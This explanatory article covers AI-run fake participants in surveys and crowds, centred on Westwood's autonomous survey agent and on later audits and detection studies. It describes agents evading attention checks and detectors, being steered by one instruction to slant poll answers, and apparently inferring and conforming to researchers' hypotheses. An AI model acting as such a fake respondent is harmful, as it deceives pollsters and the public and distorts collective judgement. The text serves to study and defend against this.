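# Fake participants run by language models in polls, consultations, reviews and forecasts

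## How crowds produce knowledge and how fake participants distort it

Polls, public consultations, review sites, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets all combine many people's judgements into a single signal, such as a percentage, a star rating or a price. Anyone who relies on that signal assumes that the people behind it exist, that each of them counts once, and that they reached their judgements at least partly independently. A fake participant is an entry that such a process counts as a distinct real person but that isn't one. People forged petitions long before computers, but a fake that could answer questions or give reasons used to take somebody's time. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have removed most of that work. Sean Westwood's experiment with an AI survey respondent suggests that a fake survey answer now costs a few cents.

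### Why many guesses beat one

The standard demonstration of crowd knowledge comes from a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card, on which they wrote their name, address and a guess at the weight of a fat ox once slaughtered and dressed. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found copying slips in both figures. The median guess was 1,208 lb, and the true weight was 1,197 lb, the same as the mean guess.

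The average matched the ox's weight exactly by luck, but it could be expected to come close. Individual guesses were not especially good. A quarter were below about 1,162 lb, another quarter were above 1,236 lb, and the standard deviation was about 62 lb. If visitors' errors are independent, overshoots and undershoots cancel, and the typical error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of guesses. For 787 guesses, that is 62/√787, or roughly 2 lb. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel. If the ox had looked heavier than it was to every visitor, the average would have been too high by the same amount, however many people guessed.

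Galton also explained why he trusted the cards. The fee "deterred practical joking", the prize gave people a motive to try, and no speaker had swayed the competitors beforehand. The names and addresses tied each card to a person. To fill 5% of the pool, a prankster would have had to buy 41 extra cards for just over a pound and write a different plausible name and address on each.

The Marquis de Condorcet had proved a companion result for yes-or-no questions in 1785. Suppose each juror is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. With p = 0.6, a single juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, the probability that the majority is right falls toward zero as the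 jury grows.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that their votes can still be correlated because common causes act on all of them, such as the same witness, the same concepts or even the same overheated room. If one juror is wrong, the others are therefore more likely to be wrong too. Real crowds are never fully independent, but they can still be useful. Synthetic personas are invented identities, with traits and a memory of past answers, that a language model plays. A thousand of them running on one model under one set of instructions share about as strong a common cause as anyone could construct.

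### Two formulas

Let a share f of the entries be fake. Genuine entries have mean μ and fake ones have mean m. The process then reports

(1 − f)μ + fm = μ + f(m − μ),

so fakery shifts the result by f(m − μ). Take a survey in which 490 genuine respondents favour a measure and 510 oppose it. Add 21 fakes who all favour it, and the count is 511 to 510. Here f is about 2%, m is 1 and μ is 0.49, which gives a shift of about one percentage point. Adding a small number of slanted fakes to a mostly genuine pool in this way is known as poisoning.

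A larger sample does not remove the shift. The usual margin of error is about 3 points for 1,000 respondents and 0.3 points for 100,000, but if fakes remain 2% of the pool, they still shift the result by one point. That is within the smaller survey's margin but about three times the larger survey's, so the pollster with the larger sample will report the wrong answer with more confidence. Fakes whose average answer matches the genuine average (m = μ) don't change the headline figure, but they still make the sample look larger than it is, and they can distort the figures for subgroups whose averages differ from the overall one.

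The choice of average also matters. If the Plymouth prankster had written 1,400 lb on all 41 cards, the mean would have risen by about 10 lb and the median by only about 3 lb. Writing 14,000 lb would have moved the median no further. Galton's own reason for preferring the median was democratic, that a majority of the competitors would have rejected any other figure as too high or too low.

The second formula deals with voices that move together. If n voices have an average correlation ρ between them, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average is as precise as that of

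n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voices. This is the effective number of voices. It follows from the variance of an average: for n answers that each have variance σ², the variance of the mean is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the formula gives the number of independent answers that would have the same variance. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand voices are worth 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Recruiting more hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ. A million voices at that correlation are also worth about 10.

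Small groups of puppets do surprising damage on this measure. Suppose 900 people answer independently and one operator adds 100 accounts that all give the same answer. The average correlation across all pairs is only about 0.01, yet the thousand entries are worth about 92 independent ones, down from 900 without the puppets. This calculation treats the operator's answer as an ordinary opinion counted a hundred times. If the operator has an agenda, the shift from the first formula adds further error.

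The best measurements of how correlated language models' mistakes are come from panels of models that researchers use as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that had each been voted on by 100 people, and compared the models' mistakes. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Across three datasets, ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, assuming the human annotators are interchangeable.

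Better models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each judged 91–93% of one set of examples correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three together equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still more accurate than that of a larger mixed panel equivalent to nearly three times as many independent judges, because the mixed panel's weaker members made more mistakes. Condorcet's two conditions, competence and independence, are therefore separate. In neither experiment did the models pretend to be different people, and Kohli leaves open whether persona prompts would reduce the correlation. The figures are therefore only a guide to fake crowds, but they make it seem unlikely that an operator could get independent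 answers by mixing models from different companies.

### One operator, many identities

Both formulas assume that somebody can tell how many people are behind the entries. Computer scientists had trouble telling this in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' machines store files for one another without a central owner. A user keeps copies of a file on several machines in case one is hostile, but this doesn't help if one machine is posing as all of them. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the problem. In a Sybil attack, someone gains influence in a system by controlling many identities that the system treats as separate.

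Douceur argues that without a trusted authority, the only direct way to establish that two strangers are distinct is to set them a task that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can pass as any number by reusing the same resources for each test. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers makes things worse, since enough fakes can vouch for any number of others. A system without an authority is safe only if everybody has nearly equal resources and is tested at the same time, and Douceur considered neither condition realistic at scale.

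Online surveys mostly rely on tests of this type. An attention check is a question with a known right answer, used to catch careless or automated respondents. Answering one takes a little human concentration, and a person can concentrate on only one questionnaire at a time, while software running a language model can fill in thousands in parallel. In Douceur's terms, the gap in resources between the attacker and the weakest honest participant has become enormous.

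The remaining option is certification by a trusted authority. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the only approach that could eliminate the attack entirely, but Douceur offered no method of ensuring that each participant gets exactly one certificate. In practice somebody has to do that by hand or in person, and then find and revoke lost or stolen certificates. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to enforce the limit of one per person without revealing who anyone is.

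### What a fake can do depends on the process

Some processes count participants, as in petitions, yes-or-no polls, and tallies of comments for and against a rule. Each fake participant adds one to a side's count, and what it says hardly matters. If fakes make up a share f of participants, they can move the result by at most f.

In processes that average answers, such as star ratings and crowd forecasts, more extreme answers move the result further. If a product is rated 4.5 out of 5, a fake one-star review is 3.5 stars from the mean and a fake five-star review is only half a star from it, so one fake review can lower the average seven times as much as it can raise it. Medians and trimmed averages reduce this effect, for the same reason as in the ox example.

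A public consultation in the strict sense collects facts and arguments. The official reading the submissions needs to see a good argument only once, so copies should add nothing. But copies do harm if they bury genuine submissions, or if someone counts the submissions and quotes the total as public opinion. Even a single fake submission can do harm by supplying false evidence, such as the trading losses of a shopkeeper who does not exist.

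Prediction markets weight opinions by money. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. A thousand accounts holding £1 each can buy no more than one account holding £1,000, so an attacker needs money rather than extra identities to move the price directly. Fake accounts can still be used for wash trading, in which a trader trades with himself through several accounts to make the market look busier than it is.

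### Four things people call bots

Press coverage tends to use one word for four different things, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others. One of the four is a script, which submits fixed or randomly filled entries without a language model. Scripts are an old and inexpensive method, and they tend to be detectable by their repetition and speed.

An AI-assisted response comes from a real person who used a language model to write it. That person is not a fake participant and is rightly counted once. But if thousands of people rely on the same few models, their answers may converge. The effective number of voices in the second formula would then fall, even though everyone is real.

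Autonomous agents work without a person at the keyboard. The type that matters most for polling is the autonomous survey agent, software that uses a language model to complete a whole questionnaire and keep its invented age, job and opinions consistent from page to page.

Finally, some people invent data without any participants, human or artificial, and the results exist only in a spreadsheet or press release. Checks on typing speed or internet address cannot catch this because there is no traffic to inspect, so an investigator has to ask for fieldwork records. A synthetic sample, meaning survey answers that a model generates to stand in for people's, belongs in this category only when someone presents it as answers from real people.

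### Swarms and counterfeit agreement

In January 2026, *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, in which 22 researchers warn that fleets of AI-run personas can fabricate consensus and erode the independence on which collective judgement depends (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. Unlike a swarm, which can vary its messages, older botnets repeated the same message on a schedule, and detectors caught them because independent people do not behave so alike.

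Schroeder and colleagues argue that people form opinions by looking to their peers to see what is normal, and that this often influences them more than evidence does. When an operator uses personas to plant one claim in many unconnected communities, including ones that usually disagree, separate groups appear to have each reached the same view. The paper calls this synthetic consensus. Readers give the claim the weight of many independent voices, when the effective number may be close to one. Some readers then repeat the claim, which makes the opinions of real people correlated as well. If this is right, deleting the fake accounts would not undo the damage, because the increased correlation among real people would remain.

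Much of this is forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe their routes to harm as "conditional claims that may materialize", and mention trends that could weaken those claims, such as growing scepticism towards unverified content. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a follow-up study from October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of increasing autonomy: people who use AI to produce content, sets of personas that people direct, groups of agents that adapt with reduced supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. They expect mixed human and AI operations to come first.

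The observed cases show that AI personas exist in large numbers and that there is a market for them, but not that they changed anyone's mind. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, traced at least 686 AI-run accounts that produced over 130,000 posts around the 2024 American election. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst cite a Russia-linked bot farm of 968 accounts on X, which the US Department of Justice said in July 2024 it had disrupted. They also name a company, Doublespeed, that advertises control of thousands of social accounts. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the *New York Times* identified hundreds of AI-generated political "influencers", according to Alethea, a firm that worked on the investigation and has a commercial interest in the subject.

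In simulation, AI agents have coordinated a propaganda campaign without human direction. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes an imitation of X with 50 AI agents, ten of them operators told to promote a fictitious candidate and forty playing ordinary users. A version with 500 agents gave consistent results. Because the audience was also artificial, the experiment is evidence about whether agents can organise a campaign, but it gives little evidence about whether people would be persuaded by it.

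There are reasons to doubt that they would in large numbers. The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, run by hand, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the contractor Two Six Technologies, found that even in 2026 most inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts got almost no response, typically one like, share or reply for every 3 to 50 posts. About fifteen pro-Russian accounts a year were exceptions, with tens of thousands of followers each. Schroeder and colleagues would reply that human labour and slow iteration held the older campaigns back and that AI removes both limits, but nobody has yet tested this on a real public.

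However, fakes need reach only if they have to persuade people. A survey or star rating counts an entry whether or not anyone reads it, so an account with no followers can still shift the result by its full share of f(m − μ).

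## Westwood's experiment with an AI survey respondent

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an autonomous survey agent, tested it on attention checks and similar traps, and then told it to slant its answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025, he argues that survey researchers, who have long taken a coherent set of answers as a sign that a person gave them, can no longer do so.

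### How the agent works

The agent has two layers. The first reads each page of the questionnaire, works out what kind of answer each question calls for, turns pictures and video into text, and enters the answers with timing, mouse movements and typing meant to look human. The second is a language model that chooses the answers. For each survey, the software draws a random persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party, using probabilities based on US Census estimates. It also gives the model the persona's earlier answers with every new question, so that a respondent who reports three children on page two still has three on page six.

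Westwood used o4-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, for the main experiments. He gave it about 500 words of instructions, with no guidance on individual questions. He revised the instructions while testing open-ended questions and tasks too hard for most people, then left them unchanged for everything else. Each core experiment used 300 new personas, and the whole study covers 43,800 answers to 139 questions.

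To save time, Westwood ran the mass trials without the layer that imitates a person at a browser and had the language model answer the questions directly. He demonstrated the complete system separately on Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform, including on pages that carried the badge of Google's bot detector reCAPTCHA (though the badge alone doesn't establish that the detector classified the visitor as human). The results of the mass trials are therefore evidence that the answers look human, but there is much less evidence that the clicking and typing do.

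### Passing the checks

Westwood collected 20 attention checks from the research literature and gave each one to the agent 300 times. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, with perfect scores on 18 of the 20 questions. If errors are independent, a survey with five such checks would flag fewer than one agent in a hundred. According to The Economist's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish* (2025), the errors seemed to come from personas with less than a high-school education, so even they may have suited the personas.

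Some traps test whether a respondent will make an absurd claim. No persona claimed to have visited the moon, been elected president or lived in Roscoville, Alabama, which does not exist. Other traps, called reverse shibboleths, set tasks that are easy for a machine but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution or writing a program in FORTRAN, an old programming language. A respondent who succeeds is suspect. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks. It attempted a calculus problem most often but still declined it 88.3% of the time, and the few attempts came mainly from personas with postgraduate degrees. This is weaker evidence than the attention checks because Westwood had tuned the instructions on tasks of the same kind.

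He also gave the agent a question that told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time, as did most of the other models he tried.

The personas gave consistent answers across questions. Average rent rose from $591 a month in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 in the highest. Personas aged 35 to 44 had about two children and spent four hours a week at the children's sports events. Those over 65 had about three children and spent no time at such events, and one 88-year-old explained that her children were grown. Spelling and vocabulary also matched education level. A Republican persona without a high-school diploma objected to climate rules with "Govt overreach kill jobs nd raise bills", while those with degrees wrote well-formed sentences about energy costs.

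### Where the agent looked wrong

When asked for the capitals of all 50 states, the agent got 74.8% right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for the public. Its errors did follow a human pattern. Postgraduate personas got 95.5% right and those who had not finished high school got 30.0%, while personas named their own state's capital correctly 90.7% of the time.

The agent's answers to personality questionnaires were sometimes too consistent and sometimes too nice. Researchers use a statistic called alpha to measure how well answers to related items agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On a scale of how much people enjoy thinking, the agent's alpha was 0.99, which is higher than is usual in real samples. On the Need for Chaos scale, which measures a desire to tear down the social order, it averaged 1.14 out of 7 and never endorsed two of the items. Westwood suspects that the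 model's safety training was responsible. He reports that a small change to the instructions fixed the problem, but he left it out of the experiment to avoid tailoring the agent to its own results.

No standard check flagged any of this, and Westwood uses "plausible" to mean only passing those checks. He did not compare the agent with a large sample of people or claim that its answers would be distributed like theirs.

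Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) made that comparison in *Just Be Human*, and the agent did worse. They put eleven classic questions about biases in judgement to 914 people, twelve language models and Westwood's system. One question asks the respondent to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Westwood had used a version of it to show that his agent understood what it read. Dgani and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the pattern of answers across all eleven questions, ignoring whether the answers were right. When they left Westwood's system out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, the classifier scored 0.983 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one person and one agent at random, it would rank the agent as the more machine-like about 98% of the time. The people all came from one platform, and an operator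 who knew the questions could try to imitate the human pattern.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) studied a part of the problem that Westwood's mass trials had skipped. They added advice on evading detection to his instructions and gave them to commercial agents that operate a web browser. Their five best tests used typing rhythm, reCAPTCHA scores, a reverse shibboleth in several parts, and responses to instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read. Every agent that ran without human help failed at least one test, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Six agents that independent experts built without knowing the tests also failed. An expert who knew the tests and could practise on them built an agent that the tests never detected.

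Press accounts of the original paper went further than its evidence. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, but that figure covers only attention checks. Dartmouth's announcement that the paper had won the journal's Cozzarelli Prize, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), says Westwood tested every AI detection method in use, but Zhang and colleagues note that he had not tried hidden instructions. It is fairer to conclude that the agent beat the checks survey researchers then relied on, and that researchers had better checks available if they kept them secret and changed them often.

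### Steering the answers

Westwood next tested how far a single instruction could shift the answers to a question about which country was America's main military rival. Without the instruction, the agent named China in 86.3% of answers and Russia in 13.7%. When he forbade any answer that reflected badly on China, it named China in 11.7% and Russia in 88.0%. When he forbade answers that reflected badly on Russia instead, it named China in 100%. The agent answered in English just as well when all its instructions were translated into Russian, Mandarin or Korean, so the operator need not know the language of the survey.

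Partisan instructions worked equally well. Westwood told the agent to favour one party but to go on reporting its persona's own party truthfully.

| Answer | No instruction | Favour Republicans | Favour Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote Republican for president in 2028 | 38.3% | 97.3% | 1.0% |
| Approves of Donald Trump | 34% | 98.3% | 0% |

The share of personas who called themselves Democrats stayed between 30% and 33% throughout, and the share who called themselves Republicans stayed between 23% and 27%. Pollsters often weight a sample so that its mix of parties looks right, but this doesn't correct for fake respondents that keep their party and change only their vote.

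A whole sample like this would look absurd, as Westwood acknowledges, so the realistic attack is poisoning.

In the column without an instruction, 56.3% of the personas chose the Democrat, a lead of 18 points. A fraudster who wants only the survey reward has no reason to slant the answers, but uninstructed agents could still bias a poll. If they made up 5% of the respondents in a poll of an evenly divided public, the Democrat would lead by about 0.9 points.

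### How many fakes reverse a poll

Westwood examined seven leading national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents, all backing the candidate who was behind, would have changed which candidate was ahead.

Few fakes were needed because the leads were small. One per cent of 1,599 is 16 people. A candidate ahead by 48% to 47% has about 768 supporters in the sample against 752, so 17 fakes who all name the other candidate reverse the order. In a poll of average size, 10 fakes can overturn a lead of just under 0.6 points, and 52 can overturn one of about 3.2 points. The result is much the same if the fakes replace genuine respondents instead of adding to them, because in a close race the people they replace would have split almost evenly.

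Westwood also calculated that 55 to 97 fake respondents would push the new leader's advantage past the poll's margin of error. Both figures are 45 more than the number needed to change the leader. In a sample of this size, 45 extra votes give a lead of about 2.7 points, slightly more than the usual margin of error of about 2.5 points. However, that margin applies to one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as large, because a respondent who moves from one to the other changes both shares. To exceed this larger margin, the attacker would need about 80 fakes beyond a tie, or roughly 90 to 130 in all, which is still at most 8% of the sample.

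Ordinary polls miss by similar amounts. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025), from the professional association of American pollsters, found that national presidential polls in 2024 were off by 2.6 points on average, which is about 42 respondents in a poll of 1,599. A shift of one or two points would therefore not have looked strange. But errors of this size also made a narrow lead weak evidence of who was ahead, so reversing the leader is less impressive than it sounds.

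Averaging many polls offers only limited protection. Westwood simulated an attacker who gets into five out of ten polls, each with 1,500 respondents. Fewer than 30 fakes in each of those five were enough to turn a narrow overall lead into a statistical tie. Thirty fakes move one poll's margin by about two points, so adding them to half of the polls moves the average by about one. Most subjects have too few polls to average. Pollsters may ask about an obscure policy only once or twice a year, so a single manipulated poll can determine what gets reported about it.

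### Guessing what the researcher hopes to find

Agents can distort an experiment without being told to. Westwood repeated a well-known study in which respondents read about an American military strike on another country. Some read that the country is a democracy and others that it is not, and researchers compare how many in each group support the strike. Westwood then asked the agent to guess the study's hypothesis, and it was correct in more than 84% of trials.

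Its answers also fitted the hypothesis much better than people's did. In an earlier replication with human respondents, 50% supported striking a non-democracy and 41% a democracy, a difference of 9 points. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%, a difference of 34 points.

Careless respondents and crude bots tend to make effects look smaller, while these agents exaggerate them. If 10% of a sample clicks at random, a true difference of 9 points appears as about 8. If agents like Westwood's make up that 10%, it appears as about 11.5. A researcher who expected an effect is unlikely to question a slightly larger one, and will find no extreme answers to delete.

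Westwood describes this as the agent inferring the hypothesis and conforming to it, but the experiment doesn't establish that the inference caused the answers. A model trained on a great deal of political writing might have learned to exaggerate how Americans feel about attacking democracies, and would then give the same answers without inferring the hypothesis. In a second replication, on attitudes to welfare, the agent inflated the effect by only 3 points. The data would mislead under either explanation, but disguising a study's purpose would help only if the agent's answers depend on guessing the hypothesis.

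### Five cents an answer

Westwood estimated that completing a typical survey with a commercial model costs about five cents. A standard survey pays respondents about $1.50, so the operator of an undetected agent would keep nearly 97% of the payment. The 52 fakes at the top of his range would cost $2.60 to run, and the panel would pay their operator $78. Westwood thinks this kind of petty fraud may be a more immediate threat than manipulation by foreign governments.

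The five-cent figure excludes the work of building the agent, but that work has since become less of a barrier. In early 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine ready-made combinations of model and browser software take a survey. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and, apart from the hardware, cost only electricity. The other six cost between four cents and $1.81 per survey, so the most expensive would have lost money on a $1.50 reward.

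Cheap agents can still be detected. All nine failed at least one of the checks that Rilla and colleagues had built into the survey. The agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. A fraudster would lose money at that price, but somebody who wants to move a poll might be willing to spend $324 on 52 answers.

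### Getting into the panel

The price of an answer matters only if the agent can get into the survey, which Westwood did not test. He gave his agent a questionnaire and did not try to open accounts with a panel company, get them selected for a survey, or keep them in good standing for months. He acknowledges that a real attacker would have to create bogus accounts and have the panel sample them.

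Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make this their main objection. They distinguish an agent that fills in a survey when given a link from one that remains a member of a managed panel, and note that Westwood demonstrated only the first. Companies that run their own panels keep a history for every member, check devices, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. PNAS rejected the letter in May 2026. One of its writers works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is still sound. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly fair, because he posted the code that generates the answers and held back the scripts that submit them to Qualtrics to prevent misuse.

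The hurdles can be substantial. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes the panel company's own, though the company has an obvious interest in reassuring its customers. Members need an American mobile number from a paid carrier and personal details that match public records such as the voter file. They also have to answer from the place where they registered, and Verasight limits how many surveys each can take.

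Attacking a poll takes much more work if its respondents are selected from a panel. Suppose a panel has 100,000 members and invites a random 1,600 to each poll. To have 17 fakes in an average sample, the attacker needs about 1,060 accounts, each with its own phone number and a believable history. Answering the poll would still cost less than a dollar, but the accounts would cost far more. Surveys open to anyone who clicks on a link or an advertisement don't require such accounts, and Westwood rates these surveys as the most exposed. The number of agents that have got into real panels is disputed. Zhang and colleagues examined seven platforms and found that the share of respondents who failed AI tests ranged from 6% to 41%.

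Westwood considers polls that draw telephone numbers or home addresses at random "likely" to be immune. Pew Research Center, which recruits its American panel this way, explains that it posts invitations to addresses picked from a list of nearly every home in the country, so nobody can sign themselves up. Somebody who is invited could still have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, but that would spoil only one response, because the same person could not submit more.

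## Measuring how many survey respondents are AI

Westwood showed that an agent could pass as a respondent, but he did not search a real panel for agents. Several teams did in 2026. Their estimates range from under 1% of respondents to almost 20%, excluding those for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs with a long history of bad data. The estimates differ partly because the tests detect different things. A test for autonomous survey agents may miss a person who pastes in one paragraph from ChatGPT, while a test for pasted text flags that person along with the agents.

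### The Prolific study

The lowest figures come from a team led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the recruitment company Prolific. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. They relied mainly on an automated check of the environment in which each respondent took the survey, with six behavioural indicators as a backup. They flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples, compared with about 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

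Prolific's detector had previously classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people correctly. If those were independent trials, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.4%. But the 125 surveys came from only five agents (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and one that Prolific built), which took the survey 25 times each. Catching the same agent 25 times is not much more informative than catching it once, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would catch an agent designed to hide. False alarms are less of a worry, because the detector flagged under 1% of real respondents outside MTurk, and the share it flagged wrongly can't be higher than that.

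The flagged answers did not look like the work of a language model. Gordon described them as low in consistency, comprehension and honesty, which is typical of the scripts that have filled in surveys for decades. His team also ran three AI chatbots through the same survey. Their answers were better than people's on nearly every measure of quality, and far better than the flagged ones. This is good evidence about the respondents the detector caught, but it doesn't rule out capable agents among those it passed.

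Westwood declined an invitation to work on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that nobody could verify the claims, because the company had not let outside researchers examine its detector. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, though the academic authors said the company had not paid them. Prolific's chief executive cites the results in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), alongside a guarantee that customers get back twice the cost of any response from a detected agent. He also cites the study's finding that one good respondent costs $8.26 from a panel like Prolific's and $74.43 from a marketplace that resells other companies' respondents.

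Another objection is that the study used participants with high approval ratings, meaning that researchers had accepted their earlier work. This probably kept out more scripts than capable agents, because an agent that answers better than most people could easily earn a high rating.

Another team's data give a similar figure for Prolific. *Mission Possible*, a March 2026 paper by Can Çelebi and colleagues, compared human respondents with 240 runs of AI agents. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check that only 17% of the agents passed. Since 2% of respondents failed and agents fail 83% of the time, agents made up at most about 2.4% of the sample, even if every real person passed. This assumes that agents on the platform are no better at watching video than those the team tested.

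### A second audit with higher figures

Zhang and colleagues made their tests public and tried them in person on 211 people to measure how often each test wrongly flags a human. They discarded several tests that more than 16% of real people failed. The best of the five they kept is a typing test that flags unusual pasting and text that appears too quickly, too evenly or with too few keystrokes for its length, while allowing for autocomplete.

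| Source of respondents | Number | Failed typing test | Failed any of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

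The 6% for Prolific is 12 people. If the five tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of humans, the share of agents would be (6.0 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or about 3.7%. Even that is probably too high, because research assistants ran the in-person sessions, while people at home can look up an answer or paste in text and fail the same tests without using an agent. The typing test alone gives 1.5%, not far from Gordon's result.

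False alarms of this size do not account for the whole gap on the platforms lower in the table. Respondents who use a chatbot for some of their answers might account for the rest, since they would fail a typing test but could pass a check designed to find autonomous agents. Running both sets of tests on the same respondents would help show whether they do, but Prolific would have to let outsiders use its detector. Slides from a Quirk's (2026) market-research conference announce a public contest in which MIT researchers would judge detectors on 500 people and 500 agents. The people would come from an online panel, however, so the judges would first have to make sure that they were people.

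Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22. The researchers take this to show that AI responses can shift a result. But people who use AI in surveys presumably find it more acceptable than other people do. If some of the flagged respondents were real people using AI, removing them made the sample less representative on this question.

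The two audits agree about MTurk, at least, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

### The exchange in PNAS

The argument over whether AI agents were already taking part in online studies began in February 2026, when *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) used reaction times to identify suspected bots among 39 Prolific participants. The participants had done a Posner cueing task, in which a cue hints at where a target will appear and the person responds to the target as fast as possible. Human reaction times have a long tail of slow responses, become more variable as they get slower on average, and tend to resemble those just before them. Several participants' reaction times lacked at least one of these features and looked more like random draws from a bell curve.

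The suspicious features did not all occur in the same people. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that some bots might be more sophisticated than others, but checking 39 people in three ways would be expected to produce a few odd results even without bots. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data, compared them with results from people who had done a similar task offline, and concluded that the concern was unfounded. Chetverikov also argued that nobody could make money by building a bot for one such task. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's team conceded that their markers could not establish that bots were present. In response to the point about money, they provided videos of bots, built by prompting alone, performing three standard tasks. The videos weaken the argument about money, but the team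 still has no evidence that any bot took part in their experiment.

Westwood and Samuel Frederick had meanwhile replied to the original letter in PNAS, under a title that called the evidence for contamination "real and substantial". They audited one platform, looking for signs of AI use in typing speed and pasting. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports their projection that a 4.4% rate of AI assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. For that to happen, the assisted answers would have to differ from the rest by about 52 points. In Westwood's experiment on military strikes, the effects for the agent and for humans differed by 25 points. A 52-point difference is possible on a question that chatbots nearly always answer the same way, but it would be a mistake to expect it in general.

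Rothschild and colleagues submitted their objections to PNAS on 27 February and published them after the journal's rejection on 22 May. Besides the argument about managed panels, they object that the debate treats people who get help from a chatbot as evidence for autonomous agents, although the two need different countermeasures. They saw no sign that Westwood and Frederick had used established methods to discourage AI use before measuring it, so a researcher who took ordinary precautions would probably find less. They also say that nobody can tell whether the rate is real without the questionnaire, the sampling protocol and the analysis, which the reply omitted.

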